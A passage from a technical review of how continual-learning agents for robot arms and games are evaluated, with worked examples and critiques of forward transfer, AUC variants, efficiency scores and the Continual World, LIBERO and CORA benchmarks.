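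The difference AUC − AUC_b shows how much earlier learning raised the curve. But a task that a fresh policy learns quickly leaves little room for improvement, so they divide by the room available. A policy that succeeded in every trial from the first step would have an AUC of 1, which makes the room 1 − AUC_b:

FT = (AUC − AUC_b) / (1 − AUC_b)

A score of 0 means the policy learned no faster than a fresh one, and a score of 1 means it was perfect from the start. Suppose earlier learning raises the average height from 0.50 to 0.60. The gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.50, so FT is +0.20. If earlier learning lowers the height on another task from 0.90 to 0.80, the change is again 0.10, but the possible gain was only 0.10, so FT is −1.00.

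Dividing by the room above the baseline makes sense for gains, which cannot exceed it, but losses can be much larger when the baseline is high. The score therefore never exceeds 1 but can fall as low as −AUC_b / (1 − AUC_b), which is −1 for a baseline of 0.50 and −9 for a baseline of 0.90. The two tasks in the example average −0.40, which looks like serious harm, although their mean AUC is 0.70 with or without earlier learning.

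The formula divides by zero when the baseline is exactly 1. Wołczyk and colleagues avoid such tasks by choosing ones that are neither too easy nor too hard to learn in a million steps. Anyone who applies the formula to easier tasks should report both areas with the ratio.

The sign of the score can depend on how well the baseline is tuned. A policy with an AUC of 0.60 has an FT of +0.33 against a badly tuned baseline of 0.40, but −0.14 against a well-tuned one of 0.65. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the learning algorithm's settings, and that it captures faster learning when someone might care more about how much better the policy becomes. For a pretrained policy, the baseline should start from the same pretrained weights. Otherwise, the benefits of pretraining are counted as transfer from the task sequence.

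The formula is harder to interpret when adapted to rewards without an upper limit. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Yang, Schukat and colleagues, 2025) measures the total reward in an episode, which has no maximum, so it replaces the 1 in the denominator with the largest area among the training curves. It also adds a constant to keep the areas from being negative, but this doesn't affect the result because the constant cancels out in both differences.

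The new ceiling can produce extreme scores when the best curve is only slightly above the baseline. If the baseline has an area of 50 and the best curve has 51, the best curve scores a perfect 1.00 for a one-point improvement, while a curve with an area of 40 scores −10. Such small denominators may explain some of the very low averages that Yang and colleagues report, down to −4.49 for one method on a simulated running task. Scores also change when another curve raises the ceiling, so readers can't compare them across papers.

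### How much transfer should one expect?

A forward transfer of 0.10 may be disappointing if the tasks have a lot in common, or impressive if they have almost nothing in common. To get a point of reference, Wołczyk and colleagues train a policy on one task, continue training it on another, and calculate FT for the second. They do this for every ordered pair of their ten tasks. Then they go through the sequence, take for each task the highest transfer from any single earlier task, and average:

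RT = (1/N) × the sum, over tasks i from 2 to N, of the highest FT(j → i) with j earlier than i.

Suppose the arm's transfer is 0.10 from bowl to drawer, 0.20 from bowl to button and 0.40 from drawer to button. The reference transfer (RT) is then (0 + 0.10 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.17. The first task counts as zero because nothing came before it. For Continual World's main sequence, which runs through the ten tasks twice, RT is 0.46.

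RT serves as a target because an agent that remembers everything useful should do at least as well as one that continues from the most helpful earlier task. An agent could exceed RT by combining what it learned from several tasks. RT is also likely to be too high, because it is the highest of several noisy values, and late tasks have more candidates. With ten tasks, the pairs alone require 100 two-stage combinations, each of which needs several runs to be reliable.

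The pairwise results also suggest that transfer depends on more than similarity between tasks. Some tasks, such as unplugging a peg, gained from almost any predecessor. Some policies gained relatively little from earlier training on the same task, which Wołczyk and colleagues attribute mainly to emptying the store of recent experience between stages.

### Four different scores called AUC

LIBERO also has a metric called "AUC". For each task, Liu and colleagues average the mean success rate during training with the success rates on that task after every later stage, giving each term equal weight. They then average over tasks. Because it includes success rates from later stages, this AUC is not the average height of a learning curve. With the learning curves assumed above, the arm scores (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.50 for the bowl, (0.45 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.475 for the drawer and 0.70 for the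 button, so its AUC is 0.56.

This mixes learning with retention. A policy that learns the first of three tasks quickly, averaging 0.90 during training, and then drops to 0.30 for both later stages scores 0.50 on that task. A policy that averages only 0.30 during training but then holds 0.60 for both later stages gets the same score. Mixing the two can also change which method ranks higher. When Liu and colleagues tested one of their policies on LIBERO-Spatial, experience replay had a higher FWT than PackNet (0.65 against 0.55) but a lower AUC (0.56 against 0.63), because it forgot more.

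As the number of tasks grows, AUC gives more weight to retention and less to learning speed. The last task has no later stages, so its AUC measures only learning speed, while for the first of ten tasks, learning speed is one of ten terms. Over the whole score, learning speed has a weight of 61% with three tasks and 29% with ten.

Two other measures are called AUC. Du and colleagues describe LIBERO's AUC but replace the learning curve with the score right after training. The divisor in their printed formula is also too small by one, which would give the arm's drawer task an impossible score of 1.2. Yan and colleagues use the name for the average over training described earlier, which also includes no tests within a stage.

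| "AUC" according to | What it averages | The arm's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wołczyk and colleagues | Success on one task while the policy trains on it | 0.50, 0.45 and 0.70 |
| Liu and colleagues | For each task, success during training and after each later stage | 0.56 |
| Du and colleagues, with the divisor corrected | For each task, success right after training and after each later stage | 0.70 |
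| Yan and colleagues | After each stage, success on all tasks so far | 0.67 |

### When tasks come back

Every measure so far assumes that the agent trains on each task in a single stage, with a clear before and after. A household robot is more likely to put away bowls, open drawers, press buttons and then put away bowls again. If the arm goes through its three tasks twice, the second drawer stage falls between the two button stages. Any effect it has on button pressing is then both backward transfer to a skill the arm already has and forward transfer to the second button stage.

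Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget the Critic*, studied agents that repeat a sequence of five tasks in simple video games and grid worlds. They write that the two directions "become unclear" over several cycles, and replace both with one measure, Final Transfer. It is the change in performance on task i over a stage of training on task j, divided by the best performance on task i at any point. The value is positive if the stage helped and negative if it hurt.

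For example, during the drawer stage on the arm, the bowl score fell from 0.80 to 0.40, giving −0.40 / 0.80 = −0.50. The button score rose from 0.20 to 0.30, giving 0.10 / 0.90 = +0.11. The drawer score rose from 0.10 to 0.70, giving 0.60 / 0.70 = +0.86.

Poole and colleagues summarise each training task by averaging over all the tasks they test and all cycles, then multiplying by ten for readability. Their formula includes the task the agent is training on, so ordinary learning counts as transfer. Before the multiplication, the drawer stage averages +0.16 with the drawer included and −0.19 without it. Training on the drawer therefore harmed the other two tasks on average, but the summary is positive. Leaving out the training task, or reporting it separately, would solve this.

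Final Transfer does not capture temporary drops in score within a stage, so Poole and colleagues add Worst Transfer, which replaces the score at the end of the stage with the lowest score during it. If the bowl task's score had dropped to 0.20 at some point in the drawer stage, its Worst Transfer would be (0.20 − 0.80) / 0.80 = −0.75. The lowest of many noisy tests is usually lower than the lowest of a few, so Worst Transfer is comparable between two studies only if they use the same test schedule and number of trials.

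Averaging over cycles also hides changes between cycles. An agent that learns well in the first cycle and badly in the fourth can have the same average as one that is mediocre throughout. Poole and colleagues cite research in which agents gradually lose the ability to learn as tasks repeat, so it makes sense to report each cycle separately as well.

In the mixed streams of Yan and colleagues, tasks don't return in full cycles, but an agent may still practice a task before that task's own stage. Success just before the stage may then result from this practice, so it no longer shows what earlier tasks contributed.

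### Tasks that never enter the sequence

Each row has fewer cells above the diagonal than the one before, and the last row has none. The arm's first row has two such cells and its second has one, so the two rows' averages cover different tasks. A rise in the average from one stage to the next could simply mean that the harder task has dropped out.

A separate measure, zero-shot success, avoids both problems. The experimenter sets aside some tasks that never appear in training and tests the policy on them before the sequence starts and after every stage. Zero-shot success is the average success rate on these held-out tasks, and papers should report it alongside the score from before the sequence. Suppose the arm never trains on closing a cupboard, and its success rate on that task rises from 0.05 before the sequence to 0.15 after the button stage. Its final zero-shot success is 0.15, a gain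 of 0.10.

For a pretrained policy, the change can easily be negative. If the policy could close the cupboard in 40% of trials before the sequence but only 25% afterwards, training on the bowl, the drawer and the button has weakened an ability it already had. Forgetting scores for those three tasks would not show this loss, and neither would forward transfer, because the policy might still learn each new task quickly once it had demonstrations.

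Zero-shot success also differs from retention, which Tharwat and colleagues measure on tasks that the original policy could already do. The held-out tasks should be new to the policy, but this is hard to guarantee. Zhu and colleagues warn that pretraining data for VLA models often include the standard benchmarks, so a task missing from the sequence may still have been in the pretraining data.

This measure also requires more trials. Running 20 trials on each of five held-out tasks, before the sequence and after each of its three stages, takes 400 trials, more than twice the 180 needed for the arm's whole matrix. Testing only at the start and end would take 200 trials and still show the overall change.

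## How are memory and computation counted, and can everything go into one score?

A robot arm that kept every demonstration and retrained from scratch after each new task would do well on nearly all the measures so far. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tested this strategy, which they call cumulative, on ten groups of image classes. Its accuracy, averaged over every test on classes already learned, was 0.72, compared with 0.59 for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 0.38 for sequential fine-tuning. But it trains on one group in the first stage, two in the second and so on up to ten, so it processes 55 groups in total instead of ten, and it has to store all ten. A comparison that ignores memory and computation favours whichever algorithm uses the most.

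### Three efficiency ratios

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues propose three resource scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The first is for model size:

MS = min(1, (1/N) × the sum, over the N tasks, of Mem(θ_1) / Mem(θ_i))

Mem(θ_i) is the memory the model's weights use at task i. Over three tasks, a model that grows to two and then three times its original size scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.61, and one that never grows scores 1.

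The second is for stored samples:

SSS = 1 − min(1, (1/N) × the sum of Mem(M_i) / Mem(D))

M_i is the data stored at task i, and D is all the data in the sequence. Zhu and colleagues' replay method kept about 100 of 2,500 demonstrations, so it would score at least 0.96.

The third is for computation:

CE = min(1, (1/N) × the sum of ε × Ops↑↓(Tr_i) / Ops(Tr_i))

Ops↑↓(Tr_i) is the number of operations in one training pass over the data for task i, and Ops(Tr_i) is the number the algorithm used to learn the task. With the scaling factor ε at its default of 1, an algorithm that makes 20 passes scores 0.05.

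MS compares a model only with its own earlier size. A policy that grows from 15 million to 45 million weights scores 0.61, while a VLA model with a constant three billion weights, 67 times as many as the policy ends with, scores a perfect 1. MS also doesn't distinguish memory for training from memory for acting. EWC stores two extra numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance, so it scored 0.40 in the experiment, the same as a model that triples in size after the first of ten tasks. But a robot that has finished training can delete both numbers.

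SSS is too lenient, because the cumulative strategy still scored 0.55 even though it never deletes anything. That score is consistent with a store that is empty during the first stage, holds nine tenths of the data during the last, and is 45% full on average. In longer sequences, the score for keeping everything approaches 0.5 rather than zero.

CE depends on ε, which researchers may raise to spread out values that would otherwise be close to zero. Algorithms that make 20 and 40 passes score 0.05 and 0.025 with ε = 1, but 0.50 and 0.25 with ε = 10. If CE goes into a combined score, raising ε from 1 to 10 has the same effect as giving computation ten times the weight.

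Absolute amounts avoid some of these problems. He and colleagues report that replay uses 168 MiB per task with complete trajectories and 96 MiB with compressed internal representations, while a method called AtomicVLA uses 453 MiB. AtomicVLA's figure is exactly two bytes for each of its 226 million trainable weights, so it apparently counts weights instead of data. Weights and data can be compared directly in MiB, whereas MS and SSS divide them by different totals.

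Even absolute amounts depend on what the researchers include. Tharwat and colleagues' method, D2R, rehearses old tasks inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. On the eight new LIBERO tasks, D2R stored about 400 camera frames and reached 74.9% success, while a replay variant stored about 59,000 frames and reached 73.9%. The 400 frames don't include the world model, which other researchers had pretrained on 2.1 million robot trajectories. The replay variant didn't need a world model for these tasks, but it had to perform the old tasks again in the environment before each stage. D2R is clearly better if the world model is already available, but its advantage is much less clear if someone has to train one first.

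### Adding everything up

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also combine their measures into one number. They give each criterion c_i a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculate

CL score = the sum of w_i × c_i.

Suppose a single score combines only retention and memory efficiency. Algorithm A scores 0.95 on retention and 0.30 on memory efficiency, and algorithm B scores 0.80 and 0.90. With equal weights, B wins by 0.85 to 0.625. If retention has weight w and memory efficiency has weight 1 − w, A's total is 0.30 + 0.65w and B's is 0.90 − 0.10w. The two tie at w = 0.8, and A wins above that.

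The same thing happens in their own results. The full score has seven criteria: accuracy, remembering (1 minus forgetting), positive backward transfer, forward transfer and the three resource ratios. They report scores for several sets of weights, but give two versions of the second set, one in the table caption and one in the appendix text. Only the caption version reproduces their published scores. The last column below shows the scores the appendix version would give.

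| Strategy | Accuracy | Equal weights | Second set, caption | Second set, text (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.514 | 0.553 | 0.436 |
| Cumulative | 0.72 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.527 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0.489 | 0.645 | 0.467 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.53 | 0.577 | 0.655 | 0.509 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 0.58 | 0.486 | 0.637 | 0.461 |

Sequential fine-tuning ranks second with equal weights and last with either version of the second set of weights. About two thirds of its equal-weight score comes from the resource ratios, where it gets full marks for storing nothing and adding nothing. Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes to the model's old outputs, ranks first in two columns, but retraining on everything ranks first with the weights in the appendix text.

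Even with equal weights, criteria whose scores vary more between strategies have more influence on the ranking. Forward transfer was identical for all five strategies, so it had no effect at any weight. MS ranged from 0.40 to 1.00 and had a large effect.

There is still a case for a single score. Someone choosing one policy for a robot must weigh the criteria somehow, and others can dispute published weights more easily than unspoken ones. Fixing the weights before the experiment also prevents researchers from emphasising whichever measure their algorithm did best on. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues treat the score as optional and consider it most meaningful when a community has agreed on the criteria or an application clearly determines the weights.

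However, a weighted sum lets better scores elsewhere make up for high memory use, but a robot's memory is usually a fixed limit. If the onboard computer has 16 GB of memory, an algorithm that needs 20 GB is useless however well it retains old skills, and cutting the requirement from 8 GB to 4 GB may gain nothing. The 2023 paper *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a single objective without weights, which is to maximize average reward within a fixed limit on computation.

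A trade-off curve helps readers with different resource limits by plotting success against memory or computation at several limits, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* does for replay size. Kim and colleagues varied the share of old demonstrations they kept while fine-tuning their base policy on one assembly sequence. Final success after their full method was 0.961 with all the demonstrations, 0.908 with half, 0.875 with a tenth and 0.894 with a twentieth. A laboratory short of storage can see that discarding 95% of the demonstrations lowered success by about seven percentage points. The slight rise between a tenth and a twentieth is probably noise.

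Each budget on a curve needs its own training run and tests, so four budgets for the three-task arm would take 720 trials instead of 180. A plot also becomes hard to read when it covers several resources, but evaluators can still discard any algorithm that another one beats on every criterion, without weighting the criteria.

### Equal computation and real time

Another option is to fix the budget in advance and compare only performance. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, did this for image classifiers. They let every algorithm store all past data, since storing one large benchmark cost at most six cents a month while training on it once cost about $100. Each algorithm got the same amount of computation per step of the data stream. Distillation methods, such as Learning without Forgetting, need an extra pass through a network, so they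 got two thirds as many training iterations.

Simple replay beat every more elaborate method overall. On a stream of landmark photographs, it reached 35.7% accuracy, against 26.4% for a leading distillation method. The final gap was 11.4 points with a budget of 40 iterations per step and 3.9 points with 400, so limited computation explains much of it. Unlimited storage also favoured replay, and the result could differ for a robot that isn't allowed to keep its camera images.

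In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) added a time constraint by using a stream of 39 million photographs that continues during training. An algorithm that needs twice as much computation as simple replay updates its model only at every second step, and the old model classifies the images that arrive in the meantime. Replay reached 20.3% accuracy, compared with 16.1% for RWalk, which needs twice as much computation, and 9.1% for GSS, which needs about six times as much.

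This test assumes that replay runs exactly as fast as the stream, which favours replay. Ghunaim and colleagues therefore also slowed the stream to match each slower method. RWalk then beat ordinary replay, but replay did better than RWalk when it used the spare time for extra training steps. Without that last comparison, RWalk would have looked like the better algorithm when it had only used more computation.

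*DuoCL* (2026) bases the computation budget on the device's hardware. If a device can perform P training operations per second, and samples arrive at r per second in batches of b, the budget per batch is P × b / r operations. For example, if a robot records 10 samples per second in batches of 20, and its computer can perform 5 trillion training operations per second, the budget is 10 trillion operations per batch. An algorithm that needs 30 trillion per batch can train on only one batch in three, and the evaluation still counts the batches it skips.

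These three studies used images, and comparisons of robot policies often lack the necessary figures. *REKI* (2026) collected the published training budgets of the VLA methods it compared, and none included training time or accelerator-hours. *Inline Memory Meets Reusable Skills* (2026) reports these figures, but for ordinary training on LIBERO rather than training on a sequence of tasks. Optimus-R is the method that paper introduces, and LoRA trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay frozen.

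| Method | GPU hours | Control rate (Hz) | Success with 30% of the data | Success with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, all weights trained | 560 | 17 | 72.1% | 96.9% |
| π0.5 with LoRA | 128 | 12 | 71.5% | 96.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with LoRA | 320 | 10 | 66.4% | 96.4% |
| Optimus-R | 86 | 14 | 88.6% | 97.8% |

The methods' success rates differ most when demonstrations are scarce. With all the data, they are within 1.4 points of each other, but the method that used the most GPU hours took more than six times as many as the one that used the fewest. LoRA cut the training compute for π0.5 by more than three quarters but made the policy slower to act.

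### What a robot's time costs

Reinforcement learning papers usually count environment steps, but a step can last 0.01 seconds on one robot and 0.05 seconds on another. *SafeExplorer* (2026) converts its simulated training into robot time. Its 16 million steps at 0.01 seconds take about 44 hours, while 8 million at 0.05 seconds take about 111, so the run with fewer steps would take longer on a robot. Both far exceed the roughly 20 minutes of real-world training that the paper cites for comparison.

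Training in a world model can reduce robot time during the sequence to zero, as in Tharwat and colleagues' experiment on a real arm. But people first had to steer the arm through six hours of free play and 700 demonstrations, and a fair account would include that work.

Resets take up people's time too. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that standard experiments reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, and they consider a reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps more realistic. Over a million steps, resetting every 1,000 steps means 1,000 resets, or nearly 17 hours of work if each takes a minute. The longer intervals would mean one to ten resets.

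They then tested what happens when resets are rare. With frequent resets, a simulated arm learned to close a door and to insert a peg, with a perfect score of 1.00 on each task. With rare resets, the standard algorithm scored zero on both. An algorithm that also learned to undo the task scored 1.00 on the door but still zero on the peg. Two algorithms with equal success may therefore need very different numbers of resets. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) shows this difference by plotting success against the number of resets.

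Researchers can also match methods by preparation time. In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three methods one hour each to prepare data for conditions in which a real arm had failed. One method collected new demonstrations and reached 71.25% success under those conditions. The other two spent 50 minutes reconstructing the scene in a simulator and 10 minutes collecting experience in 256 parallel copies. One of these varied the scene broadly and reached 77.5%. The other, F4R, concentrated on the diagnosed failures and reached 90%.

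The hour doesn't include the training that followed, and the two simulator methods also used reinforcement learning on several GPUs, so their advantage over new demonstrations may partly reflect extra computation. The 12.5-point gap between the two simulator methods is more informative, because they used the same model, training settings and amount of simulated practice.

Delay in acting matters even after training ends. Many simulators pause while the policy computes, but a real bowl sliding at 10 centimetres per second moves a centimetre during a 0.1-second delay. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the reward an agent loses by acting too rarely from the reward it loses by acting on outdated observations. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes a test that captures both losses. The environment advances at fixed intervals and uses a default action,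 such as doing nothing, if the agent hasn't chosen one in time.

Continual learning can make a robot take longer to act as it gains experience. The robot in *Continual Learning for 6-DoF Grasp Synthesis via Experience and Demonstrations* (2026) compares each stored demonstration with the current scene before it grasps an object, so without a limit, its search time would grow roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The researchers cap the whole search at 1,000 milliseconds, which allows 100 milliseconds per demonstration when there are 10 but only 10 milliseconds when there are 100. Matching may therefore become less accurate as demonstrations accumulate, so a test should measure both delay and success at several memory sizes.

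## Which benchmarks are used, and what does each one test?

A benchmark for continual learning fixes the tasks and their order, what the agent perceives, how it learns and how long it trains. Rankings of algorithms often differ between benchmarks. For example, an algorithm that replays all its old experience scored 0.12 on one of the benchmarks described below and 0.89 on another.

### Ten arm tasks, learned twice

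Continual World (Wołczyk et al., 2021) uses a simulated robot arm that learns from reward. Its ten tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks with everyday objects, and include hammering, closing a faucet, placing an object on a shelf and unplugging a peg. The main sequence, CW20, runs through all ten tasks twice, with one million training steps on each task per pass.

The arm receives no camera images, only 12 numbers that give the coordinates of its gripper and of the relevant objects. It outputs four numbers that control its direction of movement and its gripper. With so little data to process, all 20 stages take about 100 hours on an eight-core machine without a graphics card. The 12 numbers don't identify the task, so the algorithm receives a signal when the task changes and uses a separate output layer for each stage.

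The table shows averages over 20 training runs. In Continual World, final success and forgetting are both averages over all 20 stages, so their sum is the average success rate right after training.

| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success right after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
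| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| VCL | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

L2, VCL, MAS and EWC all discourage changes to the weights, and L2 is the crudest because it protects every weight equally. L2 and EWC have the same forgetting score, 0.02, but L2 learned much less in the first place. Sequential fine-tuning learned almost as well as PackNet but then forgot nearly everything. PackNet also beat multitask training, so multitask training is not an upper bound here. Multitask training reached 0.51, or 0.65 after Wołczyk and colleagues adjusted for the tasks' different reward scales.

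Perfect Memory keeps all past experience and replays it, yet it had the worst forward transfer of any method. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the cause is the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and helps train the policy. Most other methods protect only the policy and let the critic adapt freely to the current task, but replay constrains both. Agents in LIBERO learn from demonstrations, which requires no critic, and this may partly explain why replay does so much better there.

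Forward transfer was lower for every method in the second half of the sequence, even though the agent had met those tasks before and would be expected to learn them faster. It fell from 0.32 to 0.08 for sequential fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the networks may have become less able to learn, or that the protection against forgetting may interfere with exploration.

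The design of the benchmark probably contributes too. When a task returns, the agent gets a new output layer and an empty store of experience, and starts by exploring at random. PackNet still has a working policy for the task under its old label, but it learns the task again and uses up more of the network. The second pass therefore tests whether an agent can reuse what its network has learned internally, not whether it can recognise a familiar task.

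Later results for the same sequence can be hard to compare with these because some studies use a different version of Meta-World. The original ten tasks come from version 1, while version 2 has different reward functions and longer observations. A success rate for "CW10", the single pass through the ten tasks, is therefore incomplete without the version number.

Results also depend on the learning algorithm. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues (2022) ran CW10 with PPO instead of the original study's reinforcement learning algorithm. Forward transfer was −4.06 for sequential fine-tuning and −7.39 for EWC, both far below any value in the table above.

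Both studies use Continual World's formula, which can give an average of −7.39 only if at least one baseline policy averaged 88% success or more over its whole training stage. The extreme values therefore partly reflect strong baselines, and they are also very uncertain because they come from only three training runs.

### LIBERO and learning from demonstrations

In LIBERO, agents learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, with 50 demonstrations for each task. Their input is camera images, a written instruction and readings from the arm's joints and gripper, instead of coordinates. Liu and colleagues created the benchmark's 130 tasks by taking common phrases, such as "open …", from descriptions of everyday human activity and filling them in with objects from the simulator.

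Three groups of ten tasks, called suites, each vary one thing:

- **LIBERO-Spatial:** The arm always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and only their positions distinguish the right one. New tasks require new spatial relationships.
- **LIBERO-Object:** The arm picks up and places a different object in each task, so it has to learn new objects while the movement stays similar.
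- **LIBERO-Goal:** The objects and their layout stay the same, but the arm has to do something different with them.

The remaining 100 tasks mix all three kinds of change. Liu and colleagues split them into LIBERO-90, which has 90 short tasks for pretraining, and LIBERO-Long, which has ten long tasks for testing. Other papers call the second set LIBERO-10.

Comparing results across the LIBERO suites can show whether an algorithm copes better with new places than with new goals. However, a suite doesn't perfectly isolate one kind of knowledge. A different object may also need a different grip, so a failure on LIBERO-Object could come from the movement or from recognition.

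In the original experiments, sequential fine-tuning learned new tasks better than the methods designed to prevent forgetting. Detailed task descriptions worked no better than text giving only the task number. Pretraining on LIBERO-90 sometimes made later learning worse, though recent VLA models seem to benefit from their far more extensive pretraining.

The type of network mattered about as much as the algorithm. The table shows LIBERO's AUC, which combines learning speed and retention, for experience replay and PackNet with three small policies. One policy processes the sequence of images with a recurrent network, and the other two use transformers with different image encoders.

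| Policy | Long: replay | Long: PackNet | Spatial: replay | Spatial: PackNet | Object: replay | Object: PackNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with recurrent network | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| ResNet with transformer | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Vision transformer with transformer | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On LIBERO-Long, replay beats PackNet with the second policy and loses to it with the third, so researchers who tested only one of these policies could have recommended either algorithm. Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer raised replay's score on this suite from 0.08 to 0.32, a larger change than switching between replay and PackNet made with any policy.

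By 2026, LIBERO had become the usual simulated test for continual learning with large pretrained policies, probably because it already supplies the images, instructions and demonstrations they need. Parts of it are becoming too easy. *RIFAR* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 97.5 out of 100 on LIBERO-Object for replay with ten stored demonstrations per task, and 99.4 with all 50, which leaves almost no room for a better algorithm to score higher.

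### One name, several protocols

Liu and colleagues train on a suite's ten tasks one at a time. Some of the 2026 studies do the same, but others first train the policy on half or more of the tasks together. The protocols in the table differ widely, and *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them.

| Study | Tasks | First stage | Later stages | Training per later stage |
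|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | All ten in a suite | One task | Nine, one at a time | 50 passes through the data |
| Zhao and colleagues, Long | All ten in the suite | Five tasks together | Five, one at a time | 600 steps |
| Zhao and colleagues, Goal | First five in the suite | One task | Four, one at a time | 600 steps |
| Lin and colleagues | All ten in a suite | Six tasks together | Four, one at a time | 800 steps |
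| He and colleagues | Ten selected from LIBERO | One task | Nine, one at a time | 10,000 steps |

Learning several tasks together in the first stage makes the problem easier in at least two ways. The policy can learn what the tasks have in common before it has to preserve earlier learning, and there are fewer later stages in which it can forget. With six tasks in the first stage, the policy switches tasks only four times instead of nine.

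The results in Zhao and colleagues' paper fit this. Experience replay, with one stored demonstration per task, ended at 66.6% on LIBERO-Long, which had the joint start, and 53.6% on LIBERO-Goal. Multitask training reached 92.4% and 98.4%, respectively. Replay therefore achieved 72% of the multitask result on LIBERO-Long but only 54% on LIBERO-Goal, even though multitask training did better on LIBERO-Goal. The suite, the number of tasks and the protocol all differed between the two comparisons, so the joint start may explain only part of the difference.

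A policy that forgets all but its last task scores lower when a benchmark has more tasks. Sequential fine-tuning ended at 20.0% on Zhao and colleagues' five LIBERO-Goal tasks and 10.0% on their ten LIBERO-Long tasks. In both cases it had kept almost nothing except the last task, which accounts for 20% of the score with five tasks and 10% with ten.

AUC has a similar problem. Suppose a policy masters every new task immediately but then drops to zero on all the old ones. Its AUC is 0.29 if it learns ten tasks one at a time. If it learns six together and then four singly, its AUC is 0.33 when each task counts separately, or 0.46 when the joint stage counts as one task. The policy forgets all old tasks under both schedules, so the differences come entirely from the schedule and the averaging.

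Zhao and colleagues' method, Info-VLA, is designed to preserve the relationship between images and instructions that the model learned on earlier tasks. Two published results for it differ widely. In Zhao and colleagues' paper, it reached 73.6% on LIBERO-Long and beat replay by seven points. In He and colleagues' comparison, it reached 28.6% and trailed replay by almost 42 points.

The protocol is one of several possible reasons. Zhao and colleagues trained only the part of the model that produces actions, while He and colleagues trained small sets of added weights. The tasks and training lengths also differed, and He and colleagues were running someone else's method. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same code under both protocols.

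PackNet's results differ even more between papers. On LIBERO-Spatial, Liu and colleagues measured an NBT between 0.07 and 0.38, depending on the policy. Lin and colleagues measured 93.9 on a scale of 100, which is almost total forgetting. PackNet freezes the weights it uses for earlier tasks, so this much forgetting is hard to explain if the test restored the right weights for each task. Lin and colleagues' result probably reflects how PackNet was set up more than the method itself.

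Because of these differences, a score labelled "LIBERO" is of little use unless the paper also reports the suite, the task order, which tasks were grouped in the first stage, the training length and the amount of stored data. Researchers who prefer to start by training on several tasks together could also run the original schedule, so that readers have one result to compare with other papers.

### What video games and 3D scenes add

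*CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) offers three game benchmarks and one set of household tasks, in which agents learn from images and reward. The researchers deliberately left out robot arms because they considered arm control a poor fit for continual reinforcement learning at the time, when learning even a single task was already hard.

The oldest of the three benchmarks consists of six Atari games. An agent goes through the sequence five times, playing each game for 50 million frames per pass, for a total of 1.5 billion frames. The games have little in common, which makes them useful for measuring forgetting but less useful for measuring transfer. They are also deterministic, so agents face the same environment in training and testing.

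The other two game benchmarks generate new levels automatically. In the Procgen sequence, an agent trains on 200 levels of each of six games and is then tested on the full range of levels. The MiniHack sequence has 15 navigation tasks, each with an easier version for training and a harder one for testing. The MiniHack tasks look much alike, so an agent without task labels has trouble telling when the task has changed.

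Testing on unseen levels can reveal a weakness that a results matrix for the training levels would not show. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues ran the Procgen sequence with CLEAR, which combines replay with training that keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour. Its total score was 11,706 on the training levels but only 8,448 on the full range of levels, a drop of 28%. Their own method, which learns a separate mask over a fixed network for each task, scored about 12,400 on both. These scores are averages of three runs and have wide error margins, so the size of CLEAR's drop is uncertain.

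CORA's household sequences, called CHORES, are closer to robotics. The agent moves through simulated rooms and receives its current camera view and a picture of the next subgoal. Three of the sequences vary the room, the type of chore or the object, and a fourth combines these changes and tests the agent on unseen situations. The agent has 12 actions, such as moving ahead, slicing an object or putting it down. When an action involves an object, the simulator selects the right one. CHORES therefore tests navigation and the order of actions more than handling objects.

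Powers and colleagues found that CLEAR did best on Atari and on some of the Procgen games, but that there was much room for improvement overall. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, lists CORA and Continual World among the tools for reproducible experiments. The two test very different abilities, since Continual World does not require an agent to process images and CORA does not require it to control joints.

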